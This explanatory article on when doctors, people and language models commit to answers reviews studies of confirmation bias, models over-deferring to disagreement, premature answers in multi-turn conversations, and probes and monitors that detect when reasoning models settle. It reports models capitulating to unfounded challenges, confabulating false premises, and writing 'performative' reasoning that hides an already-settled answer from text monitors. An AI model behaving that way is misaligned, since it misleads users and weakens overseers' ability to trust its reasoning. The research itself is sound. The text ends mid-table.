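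The study included only cases that went wrong, so it makes early commitment look worse than it is. Doctors also settle quickly on many correct diagnoses, and nobody investigates those. To find out whether doctors should think for longer, researchers have to compare doctors who do with doctors who don't.

In 2014, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues asked about 200 junior doctors to diagnose written cases on a computer. They told one group to work quickly and the other to be careful and thorough. The careful group spent about 20 seconds longer on each case, but both groups got about 45% right. An instruction to slow down may do little for doctors who lack the relevant knowledge or who spend the extra time going over the same idea.

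In *structured reflection*, doctors list the findings that support their diagnosis, those that contradict it, and those they would expect to see but don't. Then they do the same for other possible diagnoses. In a 2008 experiment by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues, the method improved junior doctors' accuracy on complex cases but not on simple ones.

In 2010 Mamede's group tested whether recently seeing a diagnosis leads doctors to give it wrongly in similar cases. They showed 36 junior doctors some cases with their diagnoses, then gave them new cases, some of which resembled the earlier ones but had different causes. The more experienced half tended to repeat a diagnosis they had just seen. Structured reflection then corrected many of these mistakes, although part of the improvement could have come from looking at the cases again.

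These were written cases, whereas with real patients a doctor can also get new evidence by ordering a test or waiting a day. Still, the results fit the rule that more thought is worthwhile only if it has a good chance of improving the answer. Searching for evidence against a diagnosis is more likely to improve it than spending more time on the evidence for it.

### When to trust an expert's first answer

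Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions almost instantly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed and ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular, learnable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

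Chess meets both conditions, since a position contains everything that matters and players soon see the results of a bad move. Picking individual shares mostly fails the first, because prices offer few reliable signs however long someone studies them. Within one profession, the conditions may hold for some decisions and not for others. An anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient responds to a drug, but a doctor in an emergency department can send patients home for twenty years without finding out which of their quick diagnoses were wrong.

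Kahneman and Klein also warned against judging an intuition by how confident the expert feels. Practice without good feedback can make an answer come faster, and so feel more right, without making it more accurate. The expert's record and training are therefore a safer guide than their confidence.

### Why slow answers seem better

People tend to value deliberation even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In the studies reported in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (2025), De Neys and Raoelison asked people to rate imaginary reasoners who either followed their intuition or reflected at length. Most descriptions also said whether the reasoner's past accuracy was high or low. Participants preferred the reflective reasoner even when both had scored 95% on past tests. They did so under time pressure too, so the preference for deliberation itself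 seems to be intuitive.

In one study, participants could win a pound by betting on who would solve a problem. About 77% bet on the accurate deliberator and 22% on the accurate intuitive reasoner, although both were described as having "very high" accuracy. That label is vague, so some participants may have assumed the deliberator was slightly more accurate. But the ratings with exact scores suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

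The researchers gave the same descriptions to two older language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, and their ratings differed from the human ones by an average of only about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The models probably learned the preference from their training text. De Neys and Raoelison warn that human advisers and AI systems could exploit this preference by making their advice look carefully considered, whatever its quality.

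## How a stated answer biases what follows

People and language models often have to answer before all the evidence is in. A doctor names a likely diagnosis before the test results arrive, and a chatbot answers a question that its user has only half explained. The answer can then affect how they treat later evidence. People tend to give too little weight to evidence against their choice. Language models also tend to keep an answer they can see in the conversation, but they can give too much weight to someone who disagrees with it.

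### Evidence that arrives after a choice

In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (Park, Arazi and colleagues, 2025), 30 people saw twelve small discs, one after another, at different angles around the centre of a screen. The angles varied randomly around an average, which participants estimated with a joystick at the end of each trial. In some trials, they had to say after the sixth disc whether the average lay to the left or right of a reference line. In others, they made no choice at that point but saw a cue that indicated the correct side 75% of the time.

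Participants relied more on a later disc if it agreed with the choice they had just made. A cue had the same effect, but weaker. The bias showed up only in the first two discs after the choice or cue.

The researchers tested whether the brain registers contrary evidence less precisely, or registers it equally well but makes less use of it. They recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, then measured how much this activity revealed about each disc's position and how much of that information influenced the final estimate. Activity in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, carried about as much information about contrary discs as about agreeing ones, but less of the information about contrary discs influenced the estimate. The evidence that the brain registered both equally well was strong for trials with a cue and weaker for trials with a choice.

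Park and colleagues conclude that people may be able to counteract the bias, because the contrary evidence is still available to them. They didn't test any way of doing so.

The bias also depends on confidence. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, asked people which way a cloud of dots was moving and how sure they were, then showed them a second cloud and asked again. The second cloud always moved in the same direction as the first, so anyone who had been wrong had good reason to switch. In some trials the researchers increased the number of dots moving in both directions, which made people slightly more confident but no more accurate. The people whose confidence rose most also had the largest drop in how often they changed their minds.

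In the drift diffusion model, a first decision could affect a second in two ways. The evidence could start closer to the threshold for the first answer, which is reasonable because the person has already seen some evidence for it. Or the drift could change, so that new evidence counts for more when it agrees with the first answer. Rollwage and colleagues found both effects, and the change in drift was larger. Brain recordings from another 25 people showed almost no build-up of contrary evidence after confident decisions. This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' result, because the brain can register evidence accurately without accumulating it towards a decision.

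### When consistency is useful

Letting a guess affect how you interpret the evidence can make up for a poor memory, though it may seem irrational. Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, showed people a set of tilted lines. Participants first said whether the overall tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise of a boundary, then reproduced the tilt. Their estimates were too far from the boundary, on the side they had chosen.

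Luu and Stocker explain this with a model in which people treat their own choice as a fact. If $\theta$ is the tilt, $m$ is what the person remembers of the lines and $C$ is the side they chose, then

$$p(\theta \mid m, C) \propto \begin{cases} p(m \mid \theta)\,p(\theta) & \text{if } \theta \text{ is on side } C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the evidence suggests a tilt of 2° clockwise, with a standard deviation of 4°. There is then a 31% chance that the true tilt is anticlockwise. Someone who has answered "clockwise" and rules out an anticlockwise tilt will estimate about 4° on average. If they remember the lines perfectly, this raises their average squared error by about a quarter.

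But two or three seconds passed before participants made the estimate, and memory of the precise angle of the lines fades quickly. The word "clockwise" is easier to remember, and it records a judgement made when the evidence was fresh. Someone who ignored that judgement and relied on a faded memory would often contradict themselves. Participants contradicted themselves in only about 4% of trials, and Luu and Stocker attribute most of these to slips such as pressing the wrong button.

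Consistency also saves work when one decision leads to another. A hiker who has decided which of two valleys they are in needs to plan only one route. If they kept both possibilities open, they would have to plan two, and the number would grow with every further uncertainty.

People may forget how uncertain their original judgement was. In another of Luu and Stocker's experiments, participants learned the correct side from a cue that was always right, instead of choosing one themselves. Their estimates showed nearly the same bias as when they had chosen, so people relied on their own fallible judgement about as much as on a certain fact.

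Rollwage and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias could also help when later evidence is distracting or misleading. It couldn't help in their task, where the later evidence always pointed to the right answer.

### A model that can see its own answer

Researchers can easily delete an answer from a model's conversation, whereas they can't make a person forget what they have just said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* to measure how much a visible answer affects what follows.

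The researchers first asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak, then asked again in the same conversation. The model's first answer was either left visible or replaced by "xx". The new message also described a second model that had answered the same question, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The second model's answer agreed with the first model's, disagreed with it, or was hidden. The second model was fictional, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy.

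Most of the analysis used Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, with 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The model's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the adviser agreed or gave no answer, the model never changed an answer it could see.

The model's confidence is better evidence of a bias than how often it kept a visible answer. Keeping an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, and some of the changes with the answer hidden happened only because the model tried again and models choose their words partly at random. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave the two options, after adjusting them to match its accuracy as closely as possible. When the first answer was hidden and there was no advice, the model's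 final confidence in that answer was about right on average. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high, even though it had no new information about the city.

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for this, one of which was that the model copied its earlier answer without reconsidering the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it wasn't just copying.

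Another possibility was that text in the conversation outweighs what the model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the conversation, so that all the relevant information was there. The model still changed its answer about half as often when it could see that answer.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer had come from a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the model favours an answer because it is its own, rather than because it appears in the conversation. Park and colleagues similarly found that people's own choices affected them more than cues did.

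Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, also favoured answers they could see. All of these models are now old.

### Too much weight on disagreement

The same experiment also revealed the opposite error. Suppose a model has confidence $p$ in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy $r$ chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)\,r}$$

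If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, a drop that large would leave the model about 37% sure, and it would switch. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose only about 10% more than it should have.

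The formula implies that a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below | Usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

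The researchers told the model that its adviser was right half the time on questions with two options, which is no better than a coin toss. The model still usually followed the adviser unless it was more than 77% sure of its own answer. This is capitulation, because the adviser's objection gave the model no reason to change its answer. Switching would be a sensible revision if the model were 70% confident and the adviser who disagreed were 90% accurate.

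When the first answer was visible, the model gave disagreement about twice the weight it should have, even after the researchers allowed for the confidence boost from seeing its own answer. These two errors partly cancelled out, leaving the model's final confidence about 9 percentage points too high on average, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. In an ordinary conversation, where its answers stay visible, such a model could seem reasonably open-minded while making two large errors.

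People and Gemma can therefore stick to an answer for different reasons. People discount evidence against their choice, while Gemma starts out overconfident in its answer and then gives disagreement too much weight. Advice to take objections more seriously might help a person, but it would probably make Gemma abandon its answer under disagreement more often.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models may learn to defer when companies train them on human ratings, but they didn't test this. Sycophancy doesn't fully explain their results, because a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement.

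A user can make a model change its answer without offering any advice. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models' answers with messages such as "Are you sure?". The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and every model became less accurate. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. The result still shows that a user can't test an answer just by questioning it, because the model may change it only because the user sounded doubtful.

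### Answering before the user has finished

People often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete tasks into pieces. One task began with the question of how long it would take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the simulated user explained that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. Jay gains only 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the message about melting will probably give three.

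The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, from writing code to summarising documents. When the models got a task in pieces over several messages, they scored 39% lower on average than when they got it all at once. Putting all the pieces in a single message removed most of the loss, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. The models could still do well on some runs, but their results varied much more between runs.

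For coding and maths, Laban and colleagues also compared conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer.

| First full answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher when their first attempt came in the last fifth of the conversation than when it came in the first fifth. The scores are for the whole conversation, so a model that answered early could still correct itself later.

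But this correlation doesn't show that waiting would have doubled the scores. Models may answer too soon on the problems they would get wrong anyway. The simulated conversations also stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so some correct first attempts may count as late only because they ended the conversation.

A different comparison gives better evidence that the earlier conversation lowers scores. When the simulated user repeated all the pieces in a final message, GPT-4o scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the repetition. When it got the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation, it scored 90.9. In both cases the last message contained everything the model needed, so most of the remaining gap probably came from the earlier conversation.

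The model's own replies are a likely cause. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models do worse on maths problems of this kind when their past replies stay in the conversation than when researchers delete them. In one case, a model invented a detail early on and carried it through to a wrong final answer. In another, it kept a flawed line of reasoning over several turns and concluded that the problem was impossible.

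Laban and colleagues found signs of the same thing in code, where programs grew longer with each attempt, apparently because the models kept parts of earlier versions that no longer fitted the request. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written when the models got the whole task at once. The researchers recommend asking the model to gather all the requirements into one message, then pasting that message into a new conversation.

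### Missing information and missing thought

The models could not have worked out how fast Jay's snowballs melt, however long they thought. This may be why the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. When information is missing, a model can ask for it, wait, or give a conditional answer, such as "three hours, if none of them melt". A conditional answer is useful immediately and shows the user what could change it.

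*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask for enough information. Suppose a model has to identify an animal that can swim and is either a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It can ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. The question about gills is enough to identify a shark, but identifying a turtle takes all three answers, and a model that stops after two will have to guess.

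Huang and colleagues recorded whether each model's answer was right and whether the model had gathered enough information to determine it. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly always recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, their estimates were more than four times as likely to be too low as too high, and they often stopped asking too soon. They could solve the logic problems when given the missing facts, so their failures came from asking for too little information rather than from poor reasoning.

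An ordinary test can miss this failure because a model may guess correctly. On MediQ, a set of medical cases, a mid-sized model chose the right answer about 60–70% of the time from the incomplete initial description. Stopping there may be reasonable if a wrong guess would do little harm, but in a hospital it usually isn't. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites several studies in which models made early assumptions and became less reliable as more information arrived.

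Making models ask questions more gradually has mixed results. On the logic problems, the models Huang and colleagues tested often gathered more of the information they needed when they could spread the same number of questions over more turns. But on some maths problems, models that could ask only one question per turn often stopped too early and guessed the answer.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tried to catch premature answers before the model gave them. They trained a probe to detect from a model's activations whether the user had provided enough information. When the probe detected missing information, the system prompted the model to ask a question instead of answering. The researchers tested this on 423 conversations with a simulated user who could reply, and compared it with leaving the model alone and with repeating all the user's messages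 before the final answer.

| Model | Premature answers, alone | Premature answers, with probe | Success, alone | Success, with probe | Success, with recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98% | 43% | 76.4% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 99% | 62% | 59.8% | 68.1% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 23% | 50.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92% | 69% | 81.1% | 85.3% | 85.6% |

The probe greatly reduced premature answers, but it significantly improved the final results for only two of the four models and made them worse for Qwen. The recap, which needs no probe, did at least as well for every model.

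Better detection wouldn't have helped much. A system that detected missing information perfectly scored at most eight percentage points higher than the probe. The probe failed to stop some premature answers, but those conversations ended with a correct answer about as often as the others, because the models revised their answers when the missing information arrived.

This is a reason not to read too much into the earlier correlation between early answers and low scores. A premature answer does lasting harm only if the model doesn't revise it, and these newer models usually revised theirs. The conversations were also short, averaging about four user messages, so a mistake could affect fewer later turns. The four models are small, so the largest current models may behave differently.

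Kamiński and colleagues also found that asking questions can do harm. When the system asked at random moments, as often as the probe did, success was 14 to 28 percentage points lower than with the probe. Their best question-asking system kept asking until the user had nothing left to add, but this required advance information about how much the user still had to say, and a real user might lose patience. Another approach is to train models to hold back from answering, as *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) does by rewarding both accuracy and abstention.

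### Answer first or reasoning first

Sometimes the user has provided all the necessary information, but the required format makes the model answer before it has thought. A company might ask for a verdict followed by an explanation, or use a form that puts the answer box above the box for reasons.

A model can end up answering before it reasons by accident. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several words and reply in a structured data format. Every reply put the answer before the reason, so the model lost the benefit of working through the letters first.

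In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models. Asking for the answer before the reasoning reduced the left-to-right models' accuracy by as much as 67%, relative to asking for the reasoning first. The loss was at most 14% for the diffusion models, which can fill in the reasoning before they fix the answer.

The order of the visible reply matters less for a reasoning model, because the model has already written a chain of thought. It can put the answer first for the reader's convenience without having committed to it early, although it may still have settled on the answer before finishing the chain of thought.

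The order also matters if the model then has to check its answer. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that a model will be too confident in an answer it can see and recognises as its own, so it may be better to run the check in a new conversation or present the answer as someone else's. However, their experiment tested short factual questions rather than long pieces of reasoning. If the answer has to come first only because of the layout, the model can write its reasoning first and a program can swap the two before anyone reads them.

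## When reasoning models settle on an answer

A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it states an answer, and the text doesn't always show when the model settled on that answer. A model that writes "Let me check option C again" might still choose C, or it might already have settled on another option. To find out which, researchers interrupt the model, read its activations, alter them, or show the unfinished text to another model. These methods can place the same decision at very different points in the reasoning because they don't measure quite the same thing.

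### Ways to find an unstated answer

In forced answering, the researcher adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to the unfinished chain of thought and records what the model writes next. Doing this after every sentence gives a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning at all. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, date the decision by the last change in the series:

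$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

If the answers run C, C, B, C, D, D, D, the last change comes between $A_3$ and $A_4$, so the model settled on D with its fourth sentence. The brief switch to B is typical. On numerical questions, the small model Qwen3-4B made more than three such switches per chain. Datta and colleagues therefore also use a smoothed series, which ignores a new answer until it has lasted for several sentences.

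A forced answer is the answer the model would give if it had to stop reasoning at that point. The model may not have settled on it, since the added phrase pushes the model to give some answer. Forced answering can also miss a shift in progress. If the model's confidence in C falls from 95% to 55%, the forced answer is still C.

A probe doesn't interrupt the model. To build a simple one, researchers run the model on several hundred yes-or-no questions and record its activations at a chosen point. They average the activations separately for the questions it went on to answer "yes" and "no", then subtract:

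$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activations for a new question line up with the direction $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Accurate predictions show that the activations contain information about the answer the model will give, but the model may not be using that information. The information may also be about the question rather than a decision. For example, a probe that detects an iPhone in a sentence about 1945 can predict that the model will call the sentence an anachronism, even if the model hasn't yet compared the iPhone with the date.

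Steering tests whether the direction $w$ affects the model's answer. Researchers add a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model writes, and check whether its answer changes from "no" to "yes". A large enough addition in any direction can disrupt the model so much that about half its yes-or-no answers change by chance. Researchers therefore need to compare the results with those from equally large additions in random directions.

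Finally, a second language model, called a monitor, can read the unfinished chain and judge whether the first model has settled on an answer. This measures what a reader could learn from the text. If a probe can predict the answer and the monitor can't, the activations contain information about the answer that the text doesn't yet show, although a more cautious monitor will make that gap look larger.

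### Answers that are readable before any reasoning

Cox and colleagues read the activations of five small models at the colon after "Let's think step by step:", the last point before any reasoning. The models come from the 2024 Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and none of them is a reasoning model. They answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a conclusion follows from a description of three books on a shelf.

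The researchers scored their probes by *AUC* ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" than to a randomly chosen question it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1. A probe with an AUC of 0.69 ranks about 69 pairs in 100 correctly.

| Task | AUC, lowest to highest of five models | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average accuracy with reasoning |
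|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that on these questions the models work out the answer while they write.

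That is plausible, but the pattern is inconsistent. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes did well. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 percentage points from reasoning and had the most predictable answers of the five models, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable. Some of the low probe scores may reflect erratic answers, because these models sample their words partly at random and a probe cannot predict that randomness.

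A predictable answer can still change. On anachronisms, the probes predicted the model's answers almost perfectly, yet replacing the model's reasoning with misleading reasoning overturned 52–78% of correct answers.

### Invented premises

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction flipped more answers than random pushes did, for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random pushes flipped fewer answers.

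The text before the flipped answers is more revealing than the flips themselves. One model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. It answered correctly without steering, but when steered towards "yes" it wrote that Messi is a basketball player, which would make the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, inventing a false premise to support an answer. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One model worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and the jeep older than a wagon, then accepted that the sports car was the newest.

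Some flips were messier. The researchers used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to label the flawed reasoning in a random sample of 200 flipped answers. It labeled 47 as confabulations and 40 as drawing conclusions that didn't follow from true premises. Another 108 had both faults, and some of these were close to gibberish. Answers with both faults became more common as the push got stronger.

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation can't come from a general breakdown, because the model has to pick a falsehood that supports the right conclusion. They also argue that when true premises precede a conclusion that contradicts them, the push must have changed the answer through something other than the written reasoning. Both arguments are reasonable, but the researchers kept pushing through the end of the reply, including the answer itself. A push towards "yes" could therefore have made "yes"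 more likely as the last word without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push just before the answer.

In the one reasoning model tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. Training a model to reason at length may make its answer depend more on what it writes, or this way of steering may not work on such a model.

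### The moment the preference stops moving

Zhang and colleagues track δ, their measure of how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", without using trained probes or forced answers. If a model always writes its most likely next token, restarting it at each point to see which answer it reaches would make any answer look settled from the first word, because the model would reproduce the same text each time.

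In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was asked whether the sum of four numbers was even and told to reply in five short lines ending with a verdict. The verdict appeared after about 43 tokens on average. The model's preference had settled 17 tokens earlier, with a margin of at least 2 in δ.

When the question was whether the first two numbers added up to more than the other two, the model gave its verdict after about 37 tokens, but its preference had settled 31 tokens earlier, almost at the start. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 100% on the even-or-odd question. A rough estimate is often enough to tell which of two sums is larger, but not whether a sum is even, which may explain why the model settled so early and why it made errors. The model also settled early on some of its wrong answers, by about 19 tokens on average.

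The lead was shorter with stricter templates, and steering moved δ slightly but rarely changed an answer. The rigid format makes the timing precise but also means the results provide little evidence about chains thousands of tokens long.

### What the text reveals, and when

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 school and university subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

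A probe that read a single token predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice on MMLU-Redux only 32% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. The researchers therefore trained a probe that weighs all the tokens so far, and its accuracy was 88%, averaged over every point in the chain. They compared this probe and forced answering with a monitor that read only the text. They instructed the monitor not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text did not clearly indicate a choice.

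On the recall questions, the probe could often predict the final answer from the beginning, while the monitor caught up only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*, because the model keeps writing as if the question were open. To measure this, they divide the chain into twentieths and compare how fast the accuracy of the two methods rises:

$$\text{performativity} = |\Delta\text{Probe} - \Delta\text{Monitor}|$$

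| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1. On the science questions, the text and the activations became more informative at almost the same pace, though the probe stayed somewhat ahead of the text. For GPT-OSS, the figure fell only by half on the science questions.

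The probe might have missed early answers to the science questions because it was trained on the recall questions and was less accurate on the science questions. But forced answering, which requires no training, shows the same pattern.

One recall question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

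On a question about Python code, however, the probe became 90% confident in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At the 38th step, the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched. A researcher who had stopped at 90% would have recorded a commitment to the wrong answer.

Boppana and colleagues also looked for such turning points across all the responses. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In these, the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation about 20 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the other responses. The figures for GPT-OSS were 53 and 96. Turning points are therefore some evidence that the model has not yet settled on an answer. In their summary, the researchers write that turning points occur almost exclusively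 in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, which seems too strong given a ratio of about two to one.

Individual turning points are much less informative, and a "wait" in the middle of a chain doesn't reliably show that the model's preference is changing at that moment. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider soon after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times, but not on science questions. For GPT-OSS, the turning points seemed to come before the jumps. These patterns changed when the researchers used a different threshold or a longer stretch of text.

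### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues look for the one sentence that does most to settle the answer. They force an answer after every sentence and record the model's confidence, $p_i$, from the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \underset{1 \le i \le n}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If confidence is 10% with no reasoning and then 15%, 20%, 85% and 90% after successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, which raises confidence by 65 points.

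In these experiments, the largest rise in confidence nearly always coincided with the point where the answer stopped changing, though it doesn't have to. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to a set of maths problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its final level. The answer seems to emerge suddenly, not gradually as in the drift diffusion model. This fits the earlier point that a calculation may give no useful clue until its last line.

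Before the boundary, models sometimes held a different answer with some confidence and later dropped it. GPT-OSS 20B's chains were more than twice as long when this happened, at 688 tokens compared with 306. Over several attempts at the same maths problem, it tended to consider the same wrong answers at similar points, which suggests that these answers were real stages in solving the problem and not noise from the interruptions.

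The boundary's position varied widely between models. Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of the chain, depending on the set of questions, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. The researchers call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it.

To test whether the later text matters, they changed some numbers by up to 5 in either direction in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. In one condition, they changed numbers after the boundary and kept the whole chain. In the other, they changed numbers up to the boundary and deleted everything after it.

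| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers clearly matter more. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a model given altered numbers after the boundary could still read the original working before it, while a model given altered numbers before the boundary had no other working to use. Altering half of the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers, so the model does read that text, even if the unaltered version rarely adds anything new. The test covered only one model and one set of problems.

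The study also excluded every chain in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every chain that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 points. This makes sense for studying how reasoning produces answers, but it means the boundary positions describe only questions where reasoning made a large difference. Across all questions, models probably settle earlier, since many of the excluded questions had a boundary at zero.

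### An answer within reach

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, report that models write 52–88% of their chain of thought after the answer is "recoverable". To find where this happens without access to activations, they cut the chain at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and let the model continue freely eight times from each. In most of their tests, the answer counts as recoverable at the first point where at least six of the eight continuations are right.

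One experiment compared letting a model continue its reasoning with forcing it to answer immediately. Qwen3-32B worked on 500 maths problems, and the comparison began once it had written a tenth of its chain of thought. At least six continuations from that point were right on 70% of the problems, while the forced answer was right on only 34%. On 208 problems, at least six continuations were right but the forced answer was wrong.

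Many answers forced this early are little more than placeholders. For example, the model had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations got this right, but the forced answer was 50. On another problem, the model had to apply a function four times and take a square root to get 256, but the forced answer was 4, an intermediate value.

Wang and Zhu show that the size of the gap puts a lower limit on how much the forcing phrase disturbs the model:

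$$P_{\text{free}}(\text{right}) - P_{\text{forced}}(\text{right}) \le d_{TV}(P_{\text{free}}, P_{\text{forced}})$$

Here $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to any outcome, and the inequality follows directly from that definition. It shows that forced answering is an intervention rather than a neutral measurement, though it doesn't explain why the phrase disturbs the model. The gap shrank from 54 percentage points a tenth of the way through the chain to under 5 at seven tenths.

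In many of these cases, the model could simply be working out the rest of the solution in each continuation. This is a simpler explanation than the claim in Wang and Zhu's title that models know the answer before they can say it. Someone who can multiply will get 17 × 24 right in eight attempts out of eight without having settled on 408 before starting. On the maths problems, sampling eight solutions from scratch gave nearly the same accuracy as continuing from a tenth of the chain, so that first tenth can't have contained much of the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, starting from scratch was 14–20 points worse than Wang and Zhu's method, which suggests that the early text helped there. The 52–88% is therefore better read as a measure of when a model can reliably solve a problem than of when it has committed to an answer.

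### Numbers, options and tools

Datta and colleagues used the same method to compare several kinds of task. The table's figures for all models cover four versions of Qwen3, from 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 20B at two levels of effort.

| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed, range over all models |
|---|---|---|
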